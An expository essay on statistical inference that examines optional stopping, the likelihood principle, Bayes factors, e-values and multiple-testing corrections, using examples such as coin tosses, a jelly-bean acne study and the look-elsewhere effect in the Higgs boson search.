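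This is optional stopping, and many statisticians would call it p-hacking, because she gave herself two chances to reject the null hypothesis. Lew simulated the procedure, assuming that she would continue only if the first p-value was below 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, she would reject a true null hypothesis about 6% of the time instead of 5%. With a threshold of 0.005, the rate would be about 0.8% instead of 0.5%. The increase is small because few first results would lead her to continue. Even if she always continued, the chance of getting a p-value of 0.002 or less at either analysis would be at most 0.4% under the null hypothesis.

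The extra observations also make the test more likely to detect a real difference. If the true difference is one standard deviation, a t test at the 5% level has a power of about 29% with five observations per group and 56% with ten. Lew complains that critics of p-hacking count the additional false positives but rarely mention the false negatives it prevents.

He also claims that the evidence is exactly what it would have been if she had planned ten observations per group, because the data are the same. In his view, optional stopping did change the procedure's error rate, which she should disclose and take into account. His claim about the evidence is easier to defend for the likelihood function than for the p-value. A p-value includes the probability of results that did not occur, and the stopping rule affects which results could have occurred. To say that 0.002 is still the right p-value,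 Lew has to calculate it for a plan that the pharmacologist did not follow.

### The same tosses under two plans

The standard example comes from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* by Lindley and Phillips (1976), and Berger and Wolpert (1988) work through it. A coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and the last toss is a tail. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favours heads.

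If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. The result is significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

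If θ is the chance of heads, the probability of the result is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The coefficients differ because nine heads and three tails can occur in 220 orders, but only 55 of them end with a tail. The first probability is four times the second for every θ, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ is the same under both plans. For example, the best-supported value, 0.75, has a likelihood ratio of 4.8 over a fair coin under either plan. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore treat the evidence as the same.

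The stopping rule drops out in the same way whenever it depends only on the data so far. The probability of getting certain data and then stopping is the probability of the data multiplied by the probability of stopping there under the rule. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, the second factor is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. It would not cancel if the reason for stopping carried information of its own. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, repeats a 1963 example of this, whose inventors admitted that they could not think of a serious one. In the example, a man is studying how often lions drink at a pool and stops when lions chase him away.

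Some Bayesians do let the stopping rule affect their conclusions. Berger and Wolpert note that Jeffreys's formal rule for choosing a prior gives one prior for 12 planned tosses and another for stopping at the third tail. After the same nine heads and three tails, the posterior mean of θ is 0.73 with the first prior and 0.76 with the second.

Analysts may not know which stopping rule the experimenter used. Chugg and colleagues imagine an analyst who receives the data 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The experimenter may have planned five observations, or planned to stop after two 1s in a row. Or each observation may have been expensive, and the boss ended the study because the p-value was already small. Without knowing the stopping rule, the analyst can calculate a likelihood ratio but not a p-value.

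### Looking again and again

Lew's pharmacologist looked at the data twice. In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe showed that error rates rise much further when an investigator keeps looking. The table gives figures from Mayo for an investigator who tests the data after every observation and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. The measurements are normally distributed with a known standard deviation.

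| Looks at the data | Chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Starting with a larger sample does not prevent this. Mayo cites a calculation by three psychologists in which a researcher begins with ten observations per group and then tests after every new one. The researcher finds a false effect 22% of the time.

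Investigators who know how many times they will look at the data can compensate with a stricter threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%. He stressed that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the looks in advance.

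Unlimited looks always lead to a rejection. Suppose an investigator looks after one observation, then after 100, 10,000, a million and so on. At each later look, 99% of the data are new, so the result depends very little on the earlier looks and has roughly a 5% chance of being significant. The chance that she has had no significant result after m looks is therefore about 0.95 to the power m, which shrinks towards zero. The same argument works for any fixed threshold, however strict.

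But she may have to wait a very long time. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest values of z that keep recurring grow roughly like √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of observations. This expression grows without limit, but it is only 2.3 at a million observations.

Savage and two colleagues acknowledged in 1963 that an experimenter who samples until p < 0.05 is certain to reject a true null hypothesis, but they held that the stopping rule makes no difference to what the data mean. Savage had defended this view at a meeting in 1959, arguing that if stopping rules alter significance levels, the fault lies with significance levels. Armitage disagreed, saying that anyone who does not know that an experimenter deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from the null hypothesis will be misled.

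### A ratio between two fixed hypotheses

Savage answered Armitage with a result about likelihood ratios. If an investigator names two simple hypotheses in advance and the null is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio for the alternative over the null ever reaches k is at most 1/k, even if she checks it after every observation and can keep sampling indefinitely.

The proof extends the argument for a fixed sample size to all sequences of data in which the ratio first reaches k at the last observation. A study can produce at most one of these sequences, because the ratio can first reach k only once. Each sequence is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Their total probability under the alternative cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under the null cannot exceed 1/k. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939.

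Blume and Choi describe an unscrupulous investigator who ignores all unfavourable evidence and keeps collecting data until they support his pet hypothesis. If he needs a ratio of 20, he will fail at least 95% of the time when the null is true. For normally distributed data, they give a close approximation to his chance of success,

exp(−0.583Δ)/k

where Δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In the earlier example with means of 0 and 0.5, he would reach a ratio of 8 in about 9% of studies, 20 in 3.7% and 32 in 2.3%. Optional stopping does make misleading evidence more common, since a single look at the data would produce a misleading ratio of 8 in at most 2.1% of studies. But the chance does not keep rising towards 100%, because more data from a true null hypothesis tend to push the ratio towards zero. If he does not succeed early, he probably never will.

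### When the alternative fits the data

Mayo calls Savage's reply a "sleight of hand". Armitage had asked about testing zero against every other value, but Savage answered for two values chosen beforehand. If the investigator may compare the null with whichever mean fits the data best, the likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2), which is at least 20 whenever z is 2.45 or more in either direction. Because that threshold is fixed, z is certain to reach it eventually if the investigator can keep collecting data and checking without limit.

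False alarms can come very early when the alternative is fitted to the data. The first five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16, and the likelihood ratio is then 32 in favour of a coin that always lands that way.

Blume and Choi accept that an investigator who keeps refitting the alternative to the data, and can collect data indefinitely, is certain to be misled. They reply that real studies have limited budgets and that nobody takes the first few observations very seriously. Suppose that a trial can enrol up to 500 patients, and the investigators check the data after each patient from the 50th onward. They stop if any alternative on the favourable side has a likelihood 20 times the null's. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that they ever stop for this reason is at most about 5.6%, even with about 450 checks and a new alternative at each one. Considering alternatives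 on both sides doubles that figure.

This is reassuring about trials of that kind. But the 5.6% depends on when the investigators start looking at the data and when they would have to stop, and on the likelihood view neither affects the evidence. Mayo asks why someone who values such safeguards before a study would let a stopping rule or an alternative fitted to the data weaken them.

### Bayes factors

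A Bayes factor allows for many alternatives without fitting them to the data, because the analyst sets their weights beforehand. Averaging the alternatives with those weights gives a single fixed probability distribution for the data. If the null is simple, the proof for two fixed hypotheses still applies, and the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches k when the null is true is at most 1/k. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a general version of this result.

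The table compares four rules for claiming an effect when measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the null mean is 0. The Bayes factor uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The middle columns give the smallest z that leads to a claim at each sample size.

| Rule | 10 observations | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Chance of ever claiming an effect if the null is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
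| p < 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 for the best-fitting mean | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 100% |
| Bayes factor of 20 | 3.04 | 3.27 | 3.59 | 4.45 | At most 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 for a mean of 0.5 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 8.10 | 250 | At most 5% |

As observations accumulate, the z needed to reach a given Bayes factor against the null rises just fast enough to stay ahead of the chance movements of z. Mayo imagines an investigator who keeps collecting data until z reaches 1.96, which happens at observation 169. The p-value, calculated as if she had planned 169 observations, is 0.05. But her observed mean is only 0.15, and the Bayes factor favours the null by 1.9 to 1. Savage's supporters can fairly say that their methods detect the problem, though they attribute it to the small effect in a large sample and not to her stopping rule.

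The guarantee generally fails when the null is composite. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) distinguish such cases from those with a simple null in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with prior weights of 99% and 1%, and the alternative is that it lands heads 95% of the time. Five heads in a row give a Bayes factor of 21 for the alternative. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the null is true, but 59% of studies will still begin with five heads. The guaranteed limit of 1/k holds only on average over the prior, which gave this coin a weight of just 1%.

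One exception is the t test. Its null is composite because the standard deviation is unknown, but using the right-Haar prior for the standard deviation restores the guarantee for every possible value of it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical inference, warns that error control can fail in other composite cases.

Many Bayesians do not think they need that guarantee, because they believe a Bayes factor of 5 should multiply the odds by 5 whatever made the investigator stop. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) tested this by simulating experiments with and without real effects. Each experiment stopped once it had at least ten observations and a p-value below 0.1, a rule a p-hacker might use. Among experiments that ended with a given Bayes factor, the ratio of real effects to true nulls still closely matched that Bayes factor.

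But the simulation drew its real effects from the same distribution that the Bayes factor assumed. A scientist studies one effect, and her prior may give it far too much or too little weight. The prior also has to be independent of the stopping time. *Safe Testing* (2019) considers priors that depend on the planned sample size. If an investigator stops early, the prior for the planned size is no longer right, and neither is the prior for the size she reached, because she did not choose that size in advance. A Bayesian therefore should not use such priors with optional stopping, although some of them still control the type I error rate.

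### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Methods based on e-values start from the guarantee against false alarms instead of from a prior. Chugg and colleagues explain an e-value as the amount a statistician ends up with after she bets one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to her if the null were true. If the null is true, she should not expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence against it.

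Suppose she bets against a fair coin by staking half her money on heads at every toss. Each head multiplies her money by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1. After nine heads and three tails, she has

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ ≈ 4.8 dollars

This is the likelihood ratio for a 75% chance of heads over a fair coin, because 0.75/0.5 is 1.5 and 0.25/0.5 is 0.5. She would have the same amount whether she had planned to toss 12 times or to stop at the third tail.

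If she had staked 20% each time instead, she would have ended with $2.64, and if she had staked everything, she would have lost it all at the first tail. She could also have divided her dollar evenly among all possible stakes, from everything on tails to everything on heads. That would have given her $1.43, which is the Bayes factor with a uniform prior. She could even have changed her stake as she went, provided that each bet depended only on earlier tosses.

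Her running total is an e-process, meaning that its average under the null is at most $1 whatever rule she uses to stop. This implies Ville's inequality, which here limits her chance of ever reaching $20 under a true null to one in 20. If the chance were higher, she could stop on reaching $20 and her average would be above $1. An investigator who rejects the null when an e-process reaches 20 therefore has a type I error rate of at most 5%, however often she looks at the data and whatever makes her stop. Statisticians call this anytime validity.

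A series of e-values is not necessarily an e-process. Suppose that at each toss the statistician ignores the earlier tosses and reports 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Each report is an e-value, since its average is 1 for a fair coin. But if she stops at the first head, her last report is always 2. She is in effect betting a new dollar on every toss, when she should bet only what the earlier tosses have left her.

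For a composite null, the statistician can play a separate game against each distribution the null includes and report the smallest total. With the coin that might be fair or might land heads 90% of the time, she could report $20 only if both totals were at least $20. This protects against the false alarms that the Bayes factor allowed.

### A trial with 30 extra patients

Chugg and colleagues use a clinical trial to show the practical difference. Researchers test a treatment on 50 patients, intending to reject the null if p is below 0.05, and get p = 0.1. Their boss is encouraged and pays for another 30 patients.

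If the researchers pool all 80 patients and calculate an ordinary p-value, it will no longer have its stated error rate. They would already have rejected 5% of true null hypotheses after the first 50 patients, so any false rejection after an extension adds to that 5%. They also can't use the standard methods for combining two p-values, because these assume that the researchers would have included the second group of patients whatever the first group showed.

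In another version of the story, the researchers tell the boss only that the result is promising but not conclusive, and he orders them to recruit the extra patients. When he learns that p was 0.1, he is discouraged and cancels the extension. The trial ends with the planned 50 patients, but p = 0.1 is still not strictly valid, because he would have extended the trial after some other results. To correct it, the researchers would need to know what he would have done after each possible result, and he may not know himself.

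Suppose the researchers had used an e-process instead. Each patient provides a measurement with a standard deviation of 1, the null mean is 0, and the researchers bet on a mean of 0.3. If p = 0.1 is one-sided, the first 50 patients turn their initial $1 into about $1.60, which is an e-value of 1.6. If the boss cancels the extension, the e-value stays at 1.6. If he goes ahead, they bet the $1.60 on the next 30 patients and can reject the null if they reach $20. Their type I error rate is at most 5% in either case, and they don't need to know why he made his decision.

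For two simple hypotheses like these, the e-process is the likelihood ratio, so it also measures how strongly the data favour one mean over the other.

### What the protection costs

In exchange for this freedom, the researchers face a harder test. The first 50 patients had an average measurement of 0.18. The next 30 would need to average 0.19 for the pooled one-sided p-value to fall below 0.05, but 0.43 to reach $20.

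The loss of power is smaller if the researchers can stop as soon as they reach $20. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level needs 69 patients to have 80% power against a mean of 0.3. An e-process checked after every patient has only about 63% power if the trial must stop at 69 patients, and reaching 80% requires allowing up to about 100. But if the true mean is 0.3, many of these longer trials end early, and the average is about 59 patients. If the treatment does nothing, most trials continue to the maximum unless the researchers also have a rule for giving up.

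These figures assume that they bet on the right effect. If the true mean were 0.15, half the effect they bet on, their money would tend neither to grow nor to shrink. They could hedge by spreading the bet over several effects, but their money would then grow more slowly than if they had bet only on the right one. Chugg and colleagues concede that different bets produce different e-values from the same data, but point out that analysts must also choose among p-values and among priors.

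Researchers can also convert an ordinary p-value into an e-value after the fact, using a formula such as

e = 0.5/√p

If the null is true and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this quantity averages 1. But p = 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single study needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. In the extended trial, p = 0.1 becomes 1.6, about the same as the direct bet. The data from the 30 new patients would then need a p-value of 0.0016 on their own to bring the total to 20, compared with 0.009 if the researchers had bet directly on a mean of 0.3.

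Investigators who can say in advance how often they will look do not need protection against every stopping rule. McPherson's threshold of 1.07% for ten looks corresponds to z = 2.55 at every look. The Bayes factor in the earlier table requires a z of at least 3.04 from ten observations onwards, and more as the sample grows. A clinical trial with a fixed protocol and a committee that meets on set dates can use planned thresholds like McPherson's. An e-process is more useful in a laboratory like the one where Lew's pharmacologist works, where nobody decided beforehand when the experiment would end.

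## When one result is picked from many tests

An investigator who keeps checking one experiment has many chances to reject the same null hypothesis. The researchers who tested 20 colours of jelly bean also had many chances of a false alarm, but each colour had its own null hypothesis. If every colour is harmless and the tests are independent, each test has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05. The probability of at least one false rejection, called the family-wise error rate, is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, one of the 20 harmless colours will reach p < 0.05, which is the number the researchers found.

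The comic says only that green's p-value is below 0.05. The p-value of 0.003 in Lew's example is harder to attribute to chance. If all 20 colours are harmless, the probability that at least one gives a p-value of 0.003 or less is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8%.

### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

The Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 works because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of twenty tests has a 0.25% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one false rejection is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the exact chance is 4.9%. To bring this up to 5%, the Dunn–Šidák correction raises the threshold slightly to 0.00256, which the green result still does not meet.

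A stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. The table shows how much harder for an effect that a single two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Number of tests | Family-wise error rate without correction | Bonferroni threshold | Power with correction | Sample size that restores 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% | Unchanged |
| 3 | 14% | 0.017 | 66% | 1.3 times as large |
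| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% | 1.9 times as large |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 25% | 2.4 times as large |
| 20,000 | Practically 100% | 0.0000025 | 3% | 3.9 times as large |

Researchers who test thousands of genes often accept some false positives and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For 20 tests and a target rate of 0.05, it compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with twice that, the next with three times that, and so on. It then rejects every null hypothesis up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

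If green were the only colour with a small p-value, it would still fail. But if red had a p-value of 0.004, red would pass its threshold of 0.005, and the procedure would reject the null hypotheses for both colours. This is a sensible way to limit the errors in a long list, but it would puzzle someone who only wanted to know about green, because the result for green now depends on red's p-value.

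### Green alone, or any colour

Lew argues that the p-value of 0.003 and the Bonferroni-corrected result do not contradict each other, because they concern different null hypotheses. The p-value is 0.003 against the local null hypothesis that green jelly beans do not cause acne, and 0.058 against the omnibus null hypothesis that no colour does. He thinks the omnibus null may be the right one when researchers are planning the study, but the local null for green becomes more important once they have the data.

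This cannot be the whole answer, because if green jelly beans cause acne, the omnibus null is false. It therefore seems strange to have stronger evidence that green is harmful than that some colour is. The omnibus p-value is weaker because its test treats every colour alike, and would have counted a p-value of 0.003 for mauve or beige in the same way. Someone who had singled out green in advance could use 0.003 against both hypotheses.

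In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024), the psychologist Mark Rubin argues against routine corrections. He says researchers need one only if they would reject a joint hypothesis after at least one significant result. Suppose they test for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and will announce a difference in "attitudes to science" if any of the three tests is significant. They then have three chances to make that announcement wrongly, so its error rate is 14%. But if they draw a separate conclusion about each subject, each conclusion rests on one test and has a 5% error rate, however many other tests they run.

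Most researchers who correct their thresholds seem to draw a separate conclusion from each test. Rubin cites García-Pérez's review of 109 psychology papers that used corrections, all of which did this. In one of Rubin's examples, a team compared students who studied one topic at a time with students who mixed topics. The two groups differed in how much they expected to learn (p = 0.003) and in how much they did learn (p = 0.048). Because there were two tests, the team had lowered the threshold to 0.025, so they reported no significant difference in actual learning. Rubin thinks they should either have claimed only that study strategy affected at least one of the two outcomes, or have tested each outcome at 0.05 and claimed both differences.

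But the Bonferroni correction supports more than the claim that at least one null hypothesis is false. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, distinguish weak control of the family-wise error rate, which applies only when every null is true, from strong control, which applies whichever nulls are true. Bonferroni gives strong control. If five colours cause acne and 15 do not, the chance of wrongly linking any of the 15 to acne is at most 15 × 0.0025, or 3.75%. Researchers who found p = 0.002 for green could therefore claim that green causes acne, not just that some colour does. Likewise, the team that studied learning was consistent if it wanted at most a 5% chance of making any false claim about the two outcomes.

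Rubin is right that the number of tests does not change the error rate for a colour the researchers would have reported on anyway. It is less clear whether the same is true when they report on a colour because it came out best. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) considers a researcher who looks at 100 correlations and tests only the largest. He holds that no correction is necessary if the conclusion is limited to that correlation, even if the researcher never mentions the other 99.

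Suppose all 20 colours are harmless, and the researchers always report the colour with the smallest p-value if it is below 0.05. They will wrongly report that green is harmful in only 3.2% of their studies, which is below 5%. But green has the smallest p-value in one study in 20, and in 64% of those studies its p-value is below 0.05. The dispute is again about which repetitions are relevant. Rubin counts all repetitions of the test on green, while his critics count only those in which green has the smallest p-value. A reader of a newspaper that would have printed a headline about any colour has good reason to care about the 64%.

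A sweet manufacturer deciding whether to replace its green dye needs to know about the green jelly beans, while a health agency deciding whether jelly beans deserve any further research needs to know about the omnibus null, that no colour has an effect. Lew, unlike Rubin, thinks that even the manufacturer should take some account of the family-wise error rate. He sees no strictly statistical way to weigh it against the local evidence, and advises scientists to be more cautious than usual when the two point to different conclusions. There is a separate dispute about whether picking green because it stood out also changes the evidence.

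### Which tests form a family

Green's p-value of 0.003 passes the Bonferroni threshold only if the family contains 16 tests or fewer. Lew points out that no set rule determines which tests to include. The researchers in the comic had already tested jelly beans without regard to colour, so one could argue for a family of 21. A laboratory that published its results in two papers, with ten colours in each, could use a threshold of 0.005 and announce that green jelly beans cause acne.

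Real practice is just as arbitrary. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) describes an experiment with two genotypes and three doses of a drug. The standard analysis produces three p-values, for genotype, dose and the interaction between them. Researchers rarely correct these but often correct comparisons between individual doses. If they use the same design to measure the activity of 20,000 genes, they usually treat one comparison of doses across all the genes as a family and ignore the other comparisons.

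One could also correct for every test in a figure or a paper, but even correcting for a whole paper would miss other people's tests on the same data. Lazic notes that more than 2,000 papers use data from a single project on Alzheimer's disease. He takes no position on which families of tests are best, but he observes that researchers can weaken the correction by dividing their tests into many small families.

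Rubin would define the family as the tests that could have supported the stated conclusion. He imagines researchers who find gender differences in attitudes to abortion (p = 0.011) but not to environmentalism (p = 0.979) or the death penalty (p = 0.150), and conclude that women are more left-wing. Any of the three tests could have led to that conclusion, so the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the abortion result is significant. Readers can check this without knowing what else the researchers tested.

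This rule makes the family easy to identify, but only by leaving out everything the researchers did not report. A laboratory that tests 20 colours and writes only about green has a family of one test. Rubin accepts this because he thinks readers should judge a hypothesis by its theoretical merits, not by how researchers arrived at it. But the joke in the comic depends on the other 19 tests, and his rule does not protect readers from researchers who hide them.

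### Dividing the prior among the colours

In a Bayesian calculation, the number of colours can affect the prior. Suppose the likelihood ratio for green is 40. This is about the highest ratio possible with a two-sided p-value of 0.003 if the alternative hypothesis gives equal weight to effects in both directions. A researcher who gave even odds beforehand that green causes acne should now give odds of 40 to 1.

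Her colleague also starts with even odds, but on the claim that one of the 20 colours causes acne, and he has no idea which. He therefore divides a probability of one half among 20 colours, which gives each a prior probability of 1/40. His prior odds of green against no effect are 1/40 to 1/2, or 1 to 20, and after the data they are

40 × 1/20 = 2 to 1

Both use the same likelihood ratio and differ only in the prior. The ratio compares the hypothesis that green is to blame with the hypothesis that no colour is. The other 19 colours are harmless under both hypotheses, so their results are equally probable under each and cancel out. Those results matter only for the possibility that another colour is to blame. If each of the other colours has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, her colleague should give green a probability of 58% and no effect a probability of 29%.

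Her even odds on green are less neutral than they may look. If she gave every colour even odds independently, the prior probability that all 20 are harmless would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. She would have been almost certain before the study that some colour of jelly bean causes acne.

This penalty depends on how many colours could plausibly be responsible, not on how many the researchers tested. A researcher who tested only green, but had no more reason to suspect it than any other colour, should still start from a prior of 1/40, although Bonferroni would require no correction for her single test. A chemist who already knew that the green dye irritates skin might give green half of the colleague's prior for an effect, or 1/4. The same data would then give him odds of 20 to 1.

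Researchers can also favour some hypotheses over others by using a weighted version of Bonferroni, described by Hartog and Lei, that divides alpha unequally. If green receives half of the 5%, its threshold is 0.025, and the other 19 colours get about 0.0013 each. A p-value of 0.003 for green would then be significant, provided the researchers chose these weights before seeing the data.

### Twenty bets

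E-values protect investigators who stop whenever they like, but they do not remove the conflict between local evidence and global error rates when one result is picked from many tests. Suppose a researcher bets a separate dollar against the null hypothesis for each colour. Her bet on green grows to $40, which gives an e-value of 40, and each of the others shrinks to 50 cents. A test of green alone at the 5% level requires an e-value of only 20, so she can reject that null.

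To test the omnibus null, she can take the average of all 20 e-values:

(40 + 19 × 0.5)/20 ≈ 2.5

This is also a valid e-value. If every colour is harmless, each bet returns at most $1 on average, so the mean of the 20 bets does too, even if their results are correlated. Splitting a single dollar into 20 five-cent bets would also have left her with $2.50. When the bets are likelihood ratios, 2.5 is also the Bayes factor for the claim that exactly one colour causes acne, with each colour equally plausible. An e-value of 2.5 is far too low to reject the omnibus null that every colour is harmless, even though the e-value for green is high enough to reject the null for green.

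She cannot get around this by reporting the largest of the 20. Suppose each $1 bet pays $20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise pays nothing, so that it returns $1 on average. If she places 20 independent bets, staking $20 in all, the chance that at least one pays out is 64%. The largest return is therefore $12.83 on average, far more than the $1 average allowed for an e-value.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that averaging is essentially the best way to combine e-values among rules that treat them all alike and remain valid however the e-values depend on one another. Whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

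She can also multiply the bets if they are independent, but here that would leave her with less than a hundredth of a cent. Multiplying works well when many colours have some effect, and averaging works better when only one does.

She could also try to name green while keeping the family-wise error rate at 5%. Hartog and Lei's method for this averages green's e-value with those of every possible selection of the other colours, and each average must reach 20. The hardest selection to pass is all 19 others, which would require an e-value of about 390 for green.

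### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists face a version of the jelly-bean problem with a continuous range of possible masses in place of a countable set of colours. They look for a new particle by plotting how many collisions they recorded at each mass and searching for a bump above the expected background. If theory predicts the particle's mass, they need to test only that mass. Otherwise they scan a range of masses and look at the largest bump.

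Physicists who search a range of masses for a new particle report two p-values for an excess they observe. The local p-value is the probability, if there is no new particle, of an excess at least that significant at the same mass. The global p-value is the probability of such an excess anywhere in the range. Physicists call the difference between the two the look-elsewhere effect, and the global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor. For the green jelly beans, the local p-value is 0.003, the global one is 0.058, and the trial factor is about 19. A global p-value is calculated from the data, so it is not a global error rate in Lew's sense. However, a physicist who claims a discovery only when the global p-value falls below a fixed level does control a global error rate.

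When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, it reported a local p-value of 1.7 in a billion, equivalent to 5.9 standard errors. The global p-value over the full search range of 110 to 600 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass) was about 100 times larger, equivalent to 5.1 standard errors.

Bonferroni does not suit such a scan, because a bump at one mass also raises the count at neighbouring masses, so the tests are strongly correlated. Simulating the background millions of times would give the right answer but takes a lot of computing. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a faster method. Physicists simulate the background about 100 times and count how often the test statistic rises above a low level as they scan across the masses. A formula then predicts how often it would rise above a much higher level.

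In an example that Grosso and colleagues reproduce, the range behaves like about 5.6 independent regions, and the trial factor is roughly

1 + 5.6 × 1.25 × Z

where Z is the local significance in standard errors. This gives 22 for a bump of three standard errors and 36 for one of five. The factor grows because a more significant bump has a more precisely defined mass, so the range contains more masses that the data could tell apart.

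A number close to the trial factor also appears in Bayesian calculations. A Bayesian who thinks the particle could have any mass in the range spreads the prior evenly over it, so most of the prior falls on masses where there is no bump. Grosso and colleagues show that this divides the support for a new particle by roughly the width of the range over the uncertainty in the bump's location. This division happens in the Bayes factor because the hypothesis is "a particle somewhere in the range", whereas for the jelly beans it happened in the prior odds because the hypothesis was specifically "green".

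Physicists make no such correction when they rule a particle out. For each mass, they test the hypothesis that the particle exists with that mass. A particle has only one mass, so at most one of these hypotheses can be true, and physicists can make at most one false rejection however many masses they test. In the jelly-bean study, all 20 null hypotheses can be true at once, so each test adds another chance of a false rejection.

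Choosing the range raises the same difficulty as choosing a family of tests. Earlier experiments had ruled out a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence, so physicists could have started the range there and got a smaller trial factor. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include the lower masses, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. The same reasoning is useful in other fields. The jelly-bean family, for example, should include the first test of all the colours together, since the researchers would surely have announced a link if they had found one.

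The test itself does not determine how many other tests to count. Grosso and colleagues observe that a graduate student might count only the masses tested in one analysis, while the leader of a search programme might count every analysis in the programme and the laboratory's director might count every experiment on the site. Cousins reports that the Higgs teams gave global p-values for two different mass ranges to show how much the choice mattered. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out that physicists can also make bumps appear or disappear by changing which collisions they select. A correction for the range of masses does not account for this.

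The threshold of five standard errors began as a rough correction for uncounted searches. In 1968, the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then produce about three bumps of four standard errors every year, but one of five standard errors only about once in 35 years. Physicists were also poor at judging bumps by eye. A program called GAME mixed an experimenter's real plot with a hundred plots simulated without any new particle. The first physicist to use it judged two of the simulated plots significant and dismissed his own.

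Physicists can now calculate the trial factor for a single search, but they still usually apply the threshold to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues recommend applying it to the global significance instead, which would leave the whole margin to cover other searches.

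## Does the way a result was found change the evidence?

The 19 other tests give researchers a reason to be cautious about green jelly beans, but Lew denies that they weaken the evidence. His argument has two premises:

1. The evidence about green jelly beans lies in the data from the test of green.
2. Testing the other colours did not alter those data.

If both premises are true, testing the other colours did not alter the evidence either. Lew supports the second premise by pointing out that nobody can change a result by running another test afterwards. He assumes that the tests are independent. They would not be if the researchers compared every colour with the same group of volunteers who ate no jelly beans. If those volunteers happened to have unusually clear skin, every colour would look harmful, and the results for mauve and beige would help explain the result for green.

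Lew also observes that the comic shows the pattern one would expect if the green dye caused acne. If only green were harmful, tests with 80% power would have a 30% chance of finding a significant result for green and for no other colour. If every colour were harmless, the chance would be 1.9%, so the pattern favours green by 16 to 1. His critics would point out that in 38% of studies of harmless jelly beans, exactly one colour would be significant, and the researchers could have made the same argument about that colour.

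### What a selective report leaves out

The first premise is easiest to accept when the researchers publish all 20 results, because readers then have the same data as the researchers. A reader who sees only the best result is missing the other 19.

A campaigner against food dyes might run 20 independent trials, all of green jelly beans, and publish only the one with the highest result. It shows an effect 2.97 standard errors above zero, which gives p = 0.003. If this were the only trial, it would favour a true effect of three standard errors over no effect by about 82 to 1. But a reader who knows that it was the highest of 20 must also account for the other 19 trials all falling below 2.97. If the beans do nothing, this will happen about 97% of the time. If the true effect is three standard errors, about half of all trials should exceed 2.97, and the chance that the other 19 all fall below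 it is less than one in 800,000. The campaigner's report therefore favours no effect over an effect of that size by about 10,000 to 1.

Both calculations use the same published trial, but the likelihood ratio changes because "this trial gave 2.97" and "the highest of 20 trials gave 2.97" are different facts with different probabilities. Lew's first premise therefore holds for a reader only if "the data" include how the result reached her. A likelihood ratio can account for the selection without using error rates, but only if she knows about it.

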